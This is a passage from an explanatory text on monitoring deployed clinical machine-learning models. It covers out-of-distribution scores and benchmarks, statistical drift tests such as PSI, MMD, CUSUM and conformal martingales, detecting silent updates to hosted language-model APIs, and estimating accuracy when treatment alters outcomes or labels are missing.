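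*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for judging abstention when a system receives both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Coverage is the share of familiar cases on which the system still gives advice. Selective risk is the share of advised cases on which it fails, counting every unfamiliar case it advises on as a failure. Suppose the chest X-ray model receives 1,000 scans, of which 50 show diseases outside its list.

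| Threshold | Familiar scans advised on (wrong) | Unfamiliar scans advised on | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 (95) | 50 | 100% | 14.5% |
| Moderate | 800 (40) | 10 | 84% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 500 (10) | 2 | 53% | 2.4% |

The strict threshold reduces the risk to a sixth but leaves clinicians to read 498 scans without advice, and these tend to be harder than average. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage summarises this trade-off as the average risk over all levels of coverage. A hospital still has to choose one point on the curve, based on how many extra scans its radiologists can read.

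### Benchmark results

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares many scores on 11 public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. It uses five sets of unfamiliar images: two "near" sets of objects similar to the trained classes, and three "far" sets, including surface textures, that differ more from them. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor misses when its threshold flags 5% of familiar ones.

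| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Missed, near | Missed, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.77 | 0.85 | 73% | 54% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.79 | 73% | 57% |
| *k*-th nearest training case | 0.76 | 0.90 | 77% | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.92 | 64% | 34% |

This version of the Mahalanobis score first scales all features to the same length. The nearest-neighbour score had an advantage because Lee and Kang chose *k* using the test images. Even so, every score missed well over half of the near images.

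The ranking also depends on the data and the model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the Mahalanobis distance was the weakest of the four on near images, with an AUROC of 0.75 against about 0.78 for the others. The energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the 11 ImageNet classifiers. A vendor's result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method will work on another.

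Developers can try to do better by fitting a detector to examples of unfamiliar data, but Lee and Kang show that the resulting figures can be misleading. They fitted a linear detector to the features of familiar images and half of one unfamiliar set, then tested it on the other half. When they fitted it to the other unfamiliar sets instead and tested it on the same images, the share of unfamiliar images it missed rose from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100, because the first detector had mostly learned to recognise one particular dataset.

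Their explanation is geometric. Each unfamiliar set is displaced from the familiar data in some direction in feature space. For a linear detector, the loss in separation from fitting to other sets is

‖*Δ*‖ × (1 − cos *θ*),

where *Δ* is the displacement of the test set and *θ* is the angle between it and the average displacement of the other sets. If all unfamiliar data lay in the same direction, *θ* would be 0 and nothing would be lost. The formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Fitting a single constant on one designated validation set caused no measurable loss, so light tuning appears safe. A hospital that tunes its chest X-ray monitor on knee X-rays should test it on something else, such as scans from a new machine.

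Photographs are only a rough guide to medical images, but medical imaging clearly needs a check too. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models found significantly fewer polyps when the hospital or the lighting changed, a skin-cancer model failed on under-represented skin tones, and an eye-disease model failed on unfamiliar cameras. These studies did not measure how many of the failures a novelty score would have caught.

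### Novelty and error

All four scores are designed or commonly used to detect unfamiliar cases, but an operator wants to know whether the advice is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones.

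In one of their examples, a classifier had 93.7% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Brightening the photographs by a factor of 2 lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, so if a monitor flagged all the brightened images, about four in five alarms would be for correct answers. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 37.9%, and most alarms would be for wrong answers. The notion of "unlike the training data" does not determine where between these two points the alarms should begin.

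Guérin and colleagues then tested how well a perfect novelty detector would perform. They paired each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar ones (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks) and tested two networks on each pair, for 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate the perfect detector. With new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

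A hospital normally sees a much smaller share of unfamiliar cases than these test sets contain, which makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the hospital has 2,000 cases and 20 harmful errors a day. If 10 of those cases are unfamiliar and 4 of the errors fall among them, a perfect novelty detector would raise 10 alarms, of which 4 would be right, and miss the other 16 errors. Its precision would be 40% and its sensitivity 20%.

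Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes also cannot reliably detect novelty. Scores based on its outputs measure doubt about which label is right, and a familiar image can raise that doubt if it shows two objects. These scores distinguished such images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scores based on features measure distance, but only some features are relevant to a given kind of novelty. Selecting the best features for each unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others, and nobody knows in advance which kind of novelty will occur.

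They also examined the usual remedies:

- Training the model to be unsure about a sample of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but cost over 10% in accuracy on altered images of familiar classes.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the new cases resembled the examples of "anything else" used in training.
- Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own weights worked less well as the training data grew, because that uncertainty shrinks with more data even though new kinds of input remain possible.
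- Larger models did better. With the largest, an error of over 5% remained on a hard near set, even for a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Faulty benchmarks may explain part of the poor record. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test had placed a class from the training data in the "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, Li, Lu and colleagues used different benchmarks, and the paper presents its finding as a complement to their argument.

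Li, Sha and colleagues propose using two scores with separate thresholds, so that the system gives advice only if the case looks familiar and the model seems likely to be right. On ImageNet, they added the Mahalanobis distance as a second score alongside the maximum class probability. The average selective risk fell from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were far from the training data, and from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were near it. These estimates are optimistic because the calculation picks the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage on the test data, so a second score can never make the result worse. In a stricter test on CIFAR-100, they chose the thresholds using one set of unfamiliar images and tested them on another. Two scores did slightly better than the better single score, with 26.0 against 24.9 on a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall for correct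 accepted answers.

The papers disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the idea of model scope and accepts that many existing novelty scores can serve as error detectors, if developers test them as such. Ferreira and colleagues, including Guérin, still want the tests to cover every likely kind of unfamiliar input, because a monitor may catch errors on blurred images but miss them on new diseases. When an input is truly novel, detecting novelty also detects an error, because the model has no right answer to give.

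A hospital can test the scores on its own past cases whose outcomes are known and compare how many errors each score catches at the same number of alarms. Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor only to training cases that the model classifies correctly. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left precision at about 68%.

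## Detecting change in the stream of cases

Checking each patient separately can miss a change in the patient population. If the training data include many 80-year-olds, another one will not raise an alarm, even when the share of patients that age has doubled.

Guan and colleagues explain that the maintainer detects such a change by comparing a current window of recent cases with a reference set and raising an alarm when a measure of the difference exceeds a threshold. The method needs no outcome labels. Naveed and colleagues report that maintainers therefore use changes in the inputs and predictions as a substitute for measured accuracy, although either can change while accuracy stays the same.

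### Choosing the reference, the window and the variables

The first few months of local use are usually a better reference than the training data, provided staff confirmed that the model worked well in that period. If the vendor trained the model at another hospital, local patients may already differ from the training data on the first day, and the alarm will never stop. Where the patient mix changes with the seasons, as with influenza, the maintainer may need to compare each month with the same month of the previous year.

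A rolling reference, such as the month before the current one, adapts to gradual change and so can miss it. Suppose a clinic sees 2,000 patients a month, and the share aged 75 and over rises by half a percentage point each month. Chance typically moves the share by more than a point between two months, so no single comparison stands out. After two years the share has risen by 12 points, which a comparison with a fixed reference would show clearly. Models can also get worse this slowly. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for over a year after training, though their performance gradually declined.

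A longer window detects smaller changes, but detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many cases. A longer window also delays the alarm and dilutes short events. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor on past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but with a 14-day rolling window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

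The maintainer should track how often each input is missing as well as its values. If doctors start to order a blood test for half as many patients, the results of those who still get it may look ordinary, but more results will be missing. The distribution of the model's scores is also useful to track, because the scores combine all the inputs in the way the model uses them. Leest and colleagues found that engineers typically choose monitoring rules by individual judgement and often record them only in chat messages or personal notes, where a new maintainer will have trouble finding them.

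### Three ways to compare two sets of cases

The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, compares the shares of cases in a few groups:

PSI = Σᵢ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of group *i* in the reference and *qᵢ* its share in the current window. By custom, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 calls for action. As Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out, users apply these levels without reference to error rates. The index also misses any change inside a group. If the group is "75 and over", patients could age from 76 to 90 on average without affecting it.

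The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no groups. For one numerical variable, it takes the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

*D* = maxₓ |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*cur(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of cases with a value of at most *x*. With 2,000 cases in each set, *D* exceeds 0.043 by chance about 5% of the time. The test is weak against changes that affect few cases, however extreme. Suppose the creatinine unit error from the earlier example affects only one laboratory, which supplies 2% of the results. The two curves then move apart by at most 0.02, and the test will probably miss the error.

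Testing one variable at a time also misses changes in how variables are related. In a hypothetical example, half the patients are young, the other half are old, and half of all patients have a fast pulse. The patients with a fast pulse are the young ones in the reference period but the old ones in the current window. The distributions of age and pulse are each unchanged, so neither the stability index nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects the change.

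Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It compares how similar cases are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *x*′ are cases from the reference, *y* and *y*′ are current cases, and *k* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical cases and falls with distance. A common choice is *k* = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2), where *d* is the distance between two cases. If we code each variable in the example as 0 or 1, two patients from the same period either match completely (similarity 1) or differ on both variables (similarity 0.368), for an average of 0.684. Patients from different periods always differ on exactly one variable (similarity 0.607). MMD² is then 2 × 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.15. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical. To check whether chance could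 produce such a value, the maintainer shuffles the cases between the two periods many times and recalculates MMD² each time.

MMD does not show which variable changed, depends on the choice of similarity, and can need a lot of data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied it to chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, after a neural network had reduced each image to a short list of numbers. They mixed extra male patients into the current set. With 4,000 images in each set, the test became significant once the extra men made up 40% of the current set. With 500 images, it was not significant even at 50%. Sensitivity also varied by patient group. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference,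 so a hospital has to test sensitivity separately for each group it cares about.

### The size of a change and the evidence for it

Suppose the age mix at a hospital moves from reference shares of 50/30/20% to 40/30/30% in the current window of 2,000 cases. The chi-square test compares the observed count *O* in each age group with the count *E* expected from the reference shares, and sums (*O* − *E*)² ÷ *E* across the groups.

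| Age group | Reference share | Current share | Part of stability index | Expected cases | Observed cases | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 1,000 | 800 | 40 |
| 50 to 74 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 400 | 600 | 100 |
| Total | | | 0.063 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 140 |

The stability index is about 0.06, below the usual warning level of 0.1. The chi-square value is 140 on 2 degrees of freedom (only two of the three shares can vary freely, because all three must add up to 100%). Chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, and practically never one as high as 140. With the same percentages among 40 cases, the index would still be 0.06, but chi-square would be 2.8, and chance alone would produce a higher value about a quarter of the time.

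The index estimates how large a change is, and the chi-square test measures how strong the evidence is that any change happened. With enough cases, the test will detect a change too small to matter, while the index can be large by chance when there are few cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that chance produces smaller index values as the sample grows and larger ones as the number of groups increases. When nothing has changed, an index based on ten groups and a very large reference set exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time with 100 current cases, but exceeds 0.009 less than 5% of the time with 2,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes a measure based on chi-square, with critical values that depend on the sample size, the number of groups and the amount of change the user will tolerate.

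### The cost of testing every day

A maintainer who tests 50 features every day at the 5% level will get 2.5 false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92,

so there will be at least one on 92% of days. Testing each feature at 0.1% reduces this to about 5% of days, or 18 days a year, but small changes then take longer to detect. Real features are correlated, so false alarms come on fewer days but several at a time. They also repeat from day to day when the windows overlap, because two consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of data. Leest and colleagues cite reports that two-sample tests alarm too often, which contributes to alert fatigue, where people stop responding to alarms.

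### CUSUM and the average run length

Sequential methods carry evidence forward from one observation to the next, so a small change that persists eventually triggers an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method from factory quality control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives its update rule for an upward change:

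*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *μ*₀ − *k*).

Here *xᵢ* is the new observation, *μ*₀ is the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance, often half the standard deviation *σ*. The sum starts at 0, grows when observations exceed *μ*₀ + *k*, and shrinks when they are below that value. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*, commonly 4*σ*. A second sum, with the signs of *xᵢ* and *μ*₀ reversed, detects downward changes.

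Suppose the average daily risk score of a sepsis model is normally 20%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then *k* is 1 and *h* is 8.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 21 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The sum exceeds 8 on day 8. A Shewhart chart, which tests each day separately and typically raises an alarm at 3*σ*, would not raise one because no day reached 26%.

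The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm. A maintainer wants it to be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. For a Shewhart chart, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains, the run length without a change is 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm on one observation, or 1 ÷ 0.0027 = 370. A table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares this chart with a CUSUM that uses *k* = 0.5*σ* and *h* = 5*σ*:

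| Shift in the mean | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5*σ* | 155 | 38 |
| 1*σ* | 44 | 10.4 |

With one observation a day, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 15 months and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days. Running 50 such charts on independent features would produce a false alarm roughly every 9 days.

Such tables usually assume independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean and spread, and hospital data rarely meet these assumptions. Drift detection software often uses the Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), this test usually replaces the fixed *μ*₀ with the average of all observations so far. The maintainer then doesn't have to choose a reference value, but a slow drift also shifts the average.

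*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, shows how uncertain the settings are in practice. One part tested a monitor on diabetes and sepsis data with artificial drift, using alarm thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations. The monitor detected the drift in four of six runs at every threshold. In those four runs, the average delay rose from 1.25 windows at the lowest threshold to 5.25 at the highest, while false alarms became rarer. In a larger set of 48 runs, no threshold caught every drift. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to set an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then calibrate the threshold on their own data.

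CUSUM tracks a single number, which can summarise many variables. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) applied a modified CUSUM to the MMD between old and new recordings, accumulating the relative change from each MMD value to the next.

### ADWIN and conformal test martingales

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, chooses the window length automatically. It follows a number between 0 and 1, such as whether the model issued a warning:

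1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and compare the two averages.
3. If any two averages differ by more than a limit *ε*, report a change and drop the oldest values, until no split exceeds the limit.

In its basic form the limit is

*ε* = √[(1 ÷ 2*m*) × ln(4*n* ÷ *δ*)], with 1 ÷ *m* = 1 ÷ *n*₀ + 1 ÷ *n*₁,

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their total and *δ* bounds the chance of a false alarm at each step. With *δ* = 0.002 and 1,000 cases in each part, the warning rate must change by about 12 percentage points. With 10,000 cases in each part, about 4 points are enough. A version that uses the observed variance is more sensitive when warnings are rare. While nothing changes, the window grows and the method becomes able to detect smaller changes. After an alarm, however, the new level becomes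 the baseline, so a maintainer who misses the alarm gets no reminder that the warning rate is still abnormal.

With both methods, false alarms accumulate over the years. A conformal test martingale instead limits the chance of ever raising one. It builds on the conformal p-value, which ranks a new case's strangeness among other cases. Here the comparison set is all the cases so far, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor in effect bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a factor that averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, such as

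*f*(*p*) = 0.5 ÷ √*p*.

A strange case with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and an ordinary one with *p* = 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If six successive cases have p-values of 0.04, 0.09, 0.01, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.0625, the capital grows from 1 to 2.5, 4.2, 20.8, 20.8, 52 and 104. By Ville's inequality, the capital of a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

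The drawback is slow detection after a quiet period. With this betting rule, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary case, so after 100 such cases it is a few billionths of its starting value. Strange cases must make up that loss before an alarm is possible, but they also join the comparison set and make later ones look less strange. Restarting the capital regularly solves the problem of lost capital but gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the maintainer again has only an average run length to rely on.

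### Rerunning fixed cases to detect a changed model

If these methods track only the model's outputs, they cannot distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the model. The maintainer can separate the two by running the same stored cases through the system at regular intervals. A risk model on the hospital's own computers should reproduce its old scores apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger difference means that someone has changed the model, the software or the settings.

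A hosted language model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so detecting an update requires a statistical comparison. Suppose a hospital reruns the same 200 invented triage cases every week, and about 5% of the answers differ between two runs of an unchanged model. The maintainer should then expect about 10 differences, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a week with 20 differences would suggest an update.

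Smaller changes to a model show up sooner in its probabilities than in its answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" to a hosted model and records the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. In trials on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the test separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for rerunning 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $332 for the algebra questions.

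The study monitored 189 endpoints (a particular model served by a particular company) every hour for more than four months. It compared adjacent windows of 24 replies and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the companies contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the study has no confirmed changes to check its alarms against. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

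Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, supplied log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the reply itself. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model then returns sometimes one and sometimes the other because of rounding, while even a small change to its weights can make it settle on one. Three identical replies to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model gives them a quarter of the time. The chance that an unchanged model gives three identical replies to each of five independent prompts is about 0.1%.

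Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model were redirected to an entirely different model. A hospital could run such a check every day and rerun its triage cases after an alarm, because a changed reply to a fixed prompt such as "x" doesn't show whether the medical advice got better or worse. A host could evade the check by recognising the fixed prompts and returning stored replies, although the researchers argue that being discovered would damage its reputation.

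### Harmless and harmful drift

Leest and colleagues report that practitioners find many shifts harmless and many failures undetectable from the inputs. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each patient group, weighted by the group's share of patients. In the age example, the shares change from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%, which gives a chi-square value of 140 regardless of the model's accuracy in each group. If the model is right for 90% of patients in every group, overall accuracy stays at 90%. If it is right for 95%, 90% and 75% of patients in the three groups, overall accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87.5%.

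Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, because P(Y | X) changes. This is called concept drift. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI after deployment, describes how models become tied to workflows, documentation habits and care pathways that continue to evolve. Suppose a hospital starts treating sepsis earlier, and the death rate among patients with a stated 30% risk of death falls from 30% to 20%. If the patients' records look the same on arrival, no test on the inputs or the scores can detect this change, however many cases it uses. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels cannot detect it either if they assume that P(Y | X) is stable.

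Kore and colleagues found visible drift with little measured harm in 239,235 real chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020. Their model classified 14 findings. The drift test, which used both the images and the model's outputs, detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed. This is limited reassurance because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. In tests with artificial drift, scores for individual findings also varied more than the average did.

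Drift can even distort measurements of accuracy. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks accuracy each month on a fixed quota of 90 men and 10 women, chosen to match its patients. To illustrate with invented figures, if 8% of alerts are false for men and 20% for women, the sample gives a false-alert share of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true share rises to 18.8%, but the sample still gives 9.2%. A drift alarm on patient sex would alert the maintainer that the quota needs changing.

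Subasri and colleagues found drift that did coincide with a drop in model performance. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and their monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs. At one hospital, the monitor detected shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered BNP and D-dimer tests, which are blood tests used for heart failure and blood clots. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals made what sounds like a more serious change, introducing a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The size of the AUROC drop is uncertain because some disease groups were small and the reported error margins appear to reflect repeated training of the model rather than the small number of patients.

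## Estimating accuracy when outcomes arrive late

Drift tests cannot replace a direct measure of accuracy, which requires outcome labels. These labels often arrive late, exist for only some cases, or reflect the effects of the system's advice.

The delay depends on what the model predicts. Sepsis usually appears within days, but a prediction that a patient will survive the year takes a full year to confirm, so a model's accuracy could fall for months before anyone could see it in complete figures. Calculating accuracy from only the outcomes known so far gives a biased estimate. Three months after the predictions, the only patients with a known outcome are those who have died, so every prediction of survival among them is wrong.

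Labels also depend on what clinicians investigate and treat. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals use. They counted sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ damage and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as free of sepsis, and a low risk score would count as correct.

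### Outcomes that the advice has changed

A correct sepsis warning can look like a false alarm in the record, because the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers. Across many patients, this distorts every measure that depends on the warnings.

In an invented hospital, the model warns about 100 of 1,000 patients, and the extra treatment prevents 20 cases of sepsis among them.

| | Sepsis without the system | Sepsis in the record |
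|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with a warning | 30 | 10 |
| 900 patients without a warning | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 33% |

When doctors act on a model's predictions, more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed this with a published hospital model. They took past patients with known outcomes, assumed that doctors would treat some of those the model flagged, and removed some of the bad outcomes to represent successful treatment. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. It can fall below 0.5 because the remaining bad outcomes are increasingly among patients with low scores.

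They also derived a correction. Write *D* for the recorded outcome, *A* for a warning, and *C* for the change in the overall outcome rate that the system caused. Then

precision = P(*D* | *A*) − *C* ÷ P(*A*).

In the invented hospital, the system lowered the sepsis rate from 5% to 3%, so *C* is −0.02 and the corrected precision is 0.10 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30. But nobody observes the 5%, because the system is in use. Ansari and colleagues therefore estimate *C* from the treatment. They multiply its average effect on treated patients by the share of patients treated, before and after release, and take the difference. If doctors treated 4% of patients before and 12% after, and treatment lowered the risk of those patients by 25 percentage points in both periods,

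*C* = (−0.25 × 0.12) − (−0.25 × 0.04) = −0.02.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. Those simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that a hospital can estimate the treatment effect. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, sometimes for reasons missing from the record, and this distorts the comparison with untreated patients. If the hospital estimated the effect at 30 points instead of 25, the corrected precision would be 34%. The error is smaller when the system changes which patients receive treatment but not how many, as in an intensive care unit that is always full.

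The correction also assumes that the system affects care only through its warnings. This assumption fails if a nurse sees a score of 27%, too low to trigger a warning, and acts on it. The method covers only one prediction per patient, but hospital sepsis models may produce a new score every 15 minutes.

Under the same assumption, the share of patients without a warning who stay free of sepsis needs no correction, because it is the same with or without the system. In the example, it is 880 of 900.

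Other ways around the problem have drawbacks. A hospital can withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, which gives outcomes unaffected by the model but may put those patients at risk once clinicians rely on the system. Tracking overall patient outcomes avoids that risk, but those outcomes may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Developers can add treatment to the model as an input, but this works only if the model includes everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which Ansari and colleagues say is rarely true.

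A maintainer might also monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this can raise the rate of false alarms, partly because untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk. If doctors treat everyone with a warning, no untreated patient has one, so the maintainer cannot calculate precision. The paper proposes a CUSUM procedure that accounts for treatment, but its simulations suggest that too much trust in the model may delay detection of a decline.

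### Estimates from unlabelled cases

The simplest estimate without labels is the model's average confidence. For a yes-or-no prediction, a stated risk of 10% means a confidence of 0.9 in "no". If the model is calibrated, nine in ten such predictions are right. Four cases with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95 therefore have an expected accuracy of

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 0.81, or 81%.

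This estimate fails under concept drift. Suppose a new infection spreads whose early signs look like those of a harmless one. The patients' records look the same as before, so the model returns the same confidences and the estimate stays at 81%. But the model's accuracy at each level of confidence has dropped by 20 percentage points, so its true accuracy is now 61%.

A threshold-based estimate works even if the model has always been overconfident. Suppose the model is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled cases. The maintainer finds the confidence level that exactly 850 of these cases exceed, say 0.7. If 780 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 78%. This estimate is accurate only if the share of cases above 0.7 still matches the share of correct advice, and the new infection would make it wrong too.

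More unlabelled data cannot remove the need for such assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a method that gives the right error under covariate shift generally gives a wrong one under label shift, and the reverse. For example, take a model that predicts sepsis whenever lactate is high. In the labelled data, 20% of patients have sepsis. Lactate is high in 90% of them and in 10% of the others, so the model is 90% accurate and 26% of all patients have high lactate. That share then rises to 42%:

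- If this is label shift, sepsis has become more common (40% of patients), and the model is still right for 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without. Accuracy stays at 90%.
- If this is covariate shift, the risk at each lactate level is unchanged: 69% when lactate is high and 2.7% when it is low. Accuracy falls to 0.42 × 0.69 + 0.58 × 0.973, or about 85.5%.

The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so the maintainer cannot use the lactate values to choose between the two estimates. Knowing that there is an outbreak would help.

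Disagreement between models is another common signal. If two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18%. If they make half of their errors on the same cases, they disagree on only 10%, and a maintainer who assumes independence will estimate an error rate of about 5%. Models trained on the same hospital's records are likely to share errors.

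*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists the requirements of several other methods. One needs access to the model's internals to train a set of reference models, another needs the user to say roughly which features have shifted, and a third assumes the new frequency of each label is known.

### Testing for a harmful shift

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues object in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) that such estimates carry no guarantees. Their method tests whether the error has increased, and extends a test by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas for systems whose labels arrive immediately. The original test calculates a lower limit for the average error since release and an upper limit for the average error on reference data. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen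 tolerance. The lower limit remains valid however often the maintainer checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level.

Without labels, a second model has to estimate where the errors are:

1. Developers train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the main model's error.
2. On other labelled cases, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that most of the cases above it really do have large errors.
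3. In use, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and subtracts the share that was wrongly above it in step 2.
4. It raises an alarm when the remainder exceeds the share that was correctly above the cut-off in step 2, plus a margin for chance.

Suppose the second model flags 8% of cases in step 2, 7% correctly and 1% wrongly. If it later flags 14%, subtracting the 1% flagged wrongly in step 2 leaves 13%, well above 7%. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if wrong flags do not become more common in use. The test can also miss a harmful change, because the second model sees only the inputs. With the new infection, for example, it would flag as many cases as before.

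Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and health surveys. It detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false, but the results are not fully comparable because each version defined harmful shifts differently. They also tested the method on US census data, where models trained in one state predicted incomes in others over five years. Only 2% of its alarms there were false, but it detected just 48% of harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

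### Audit sampling

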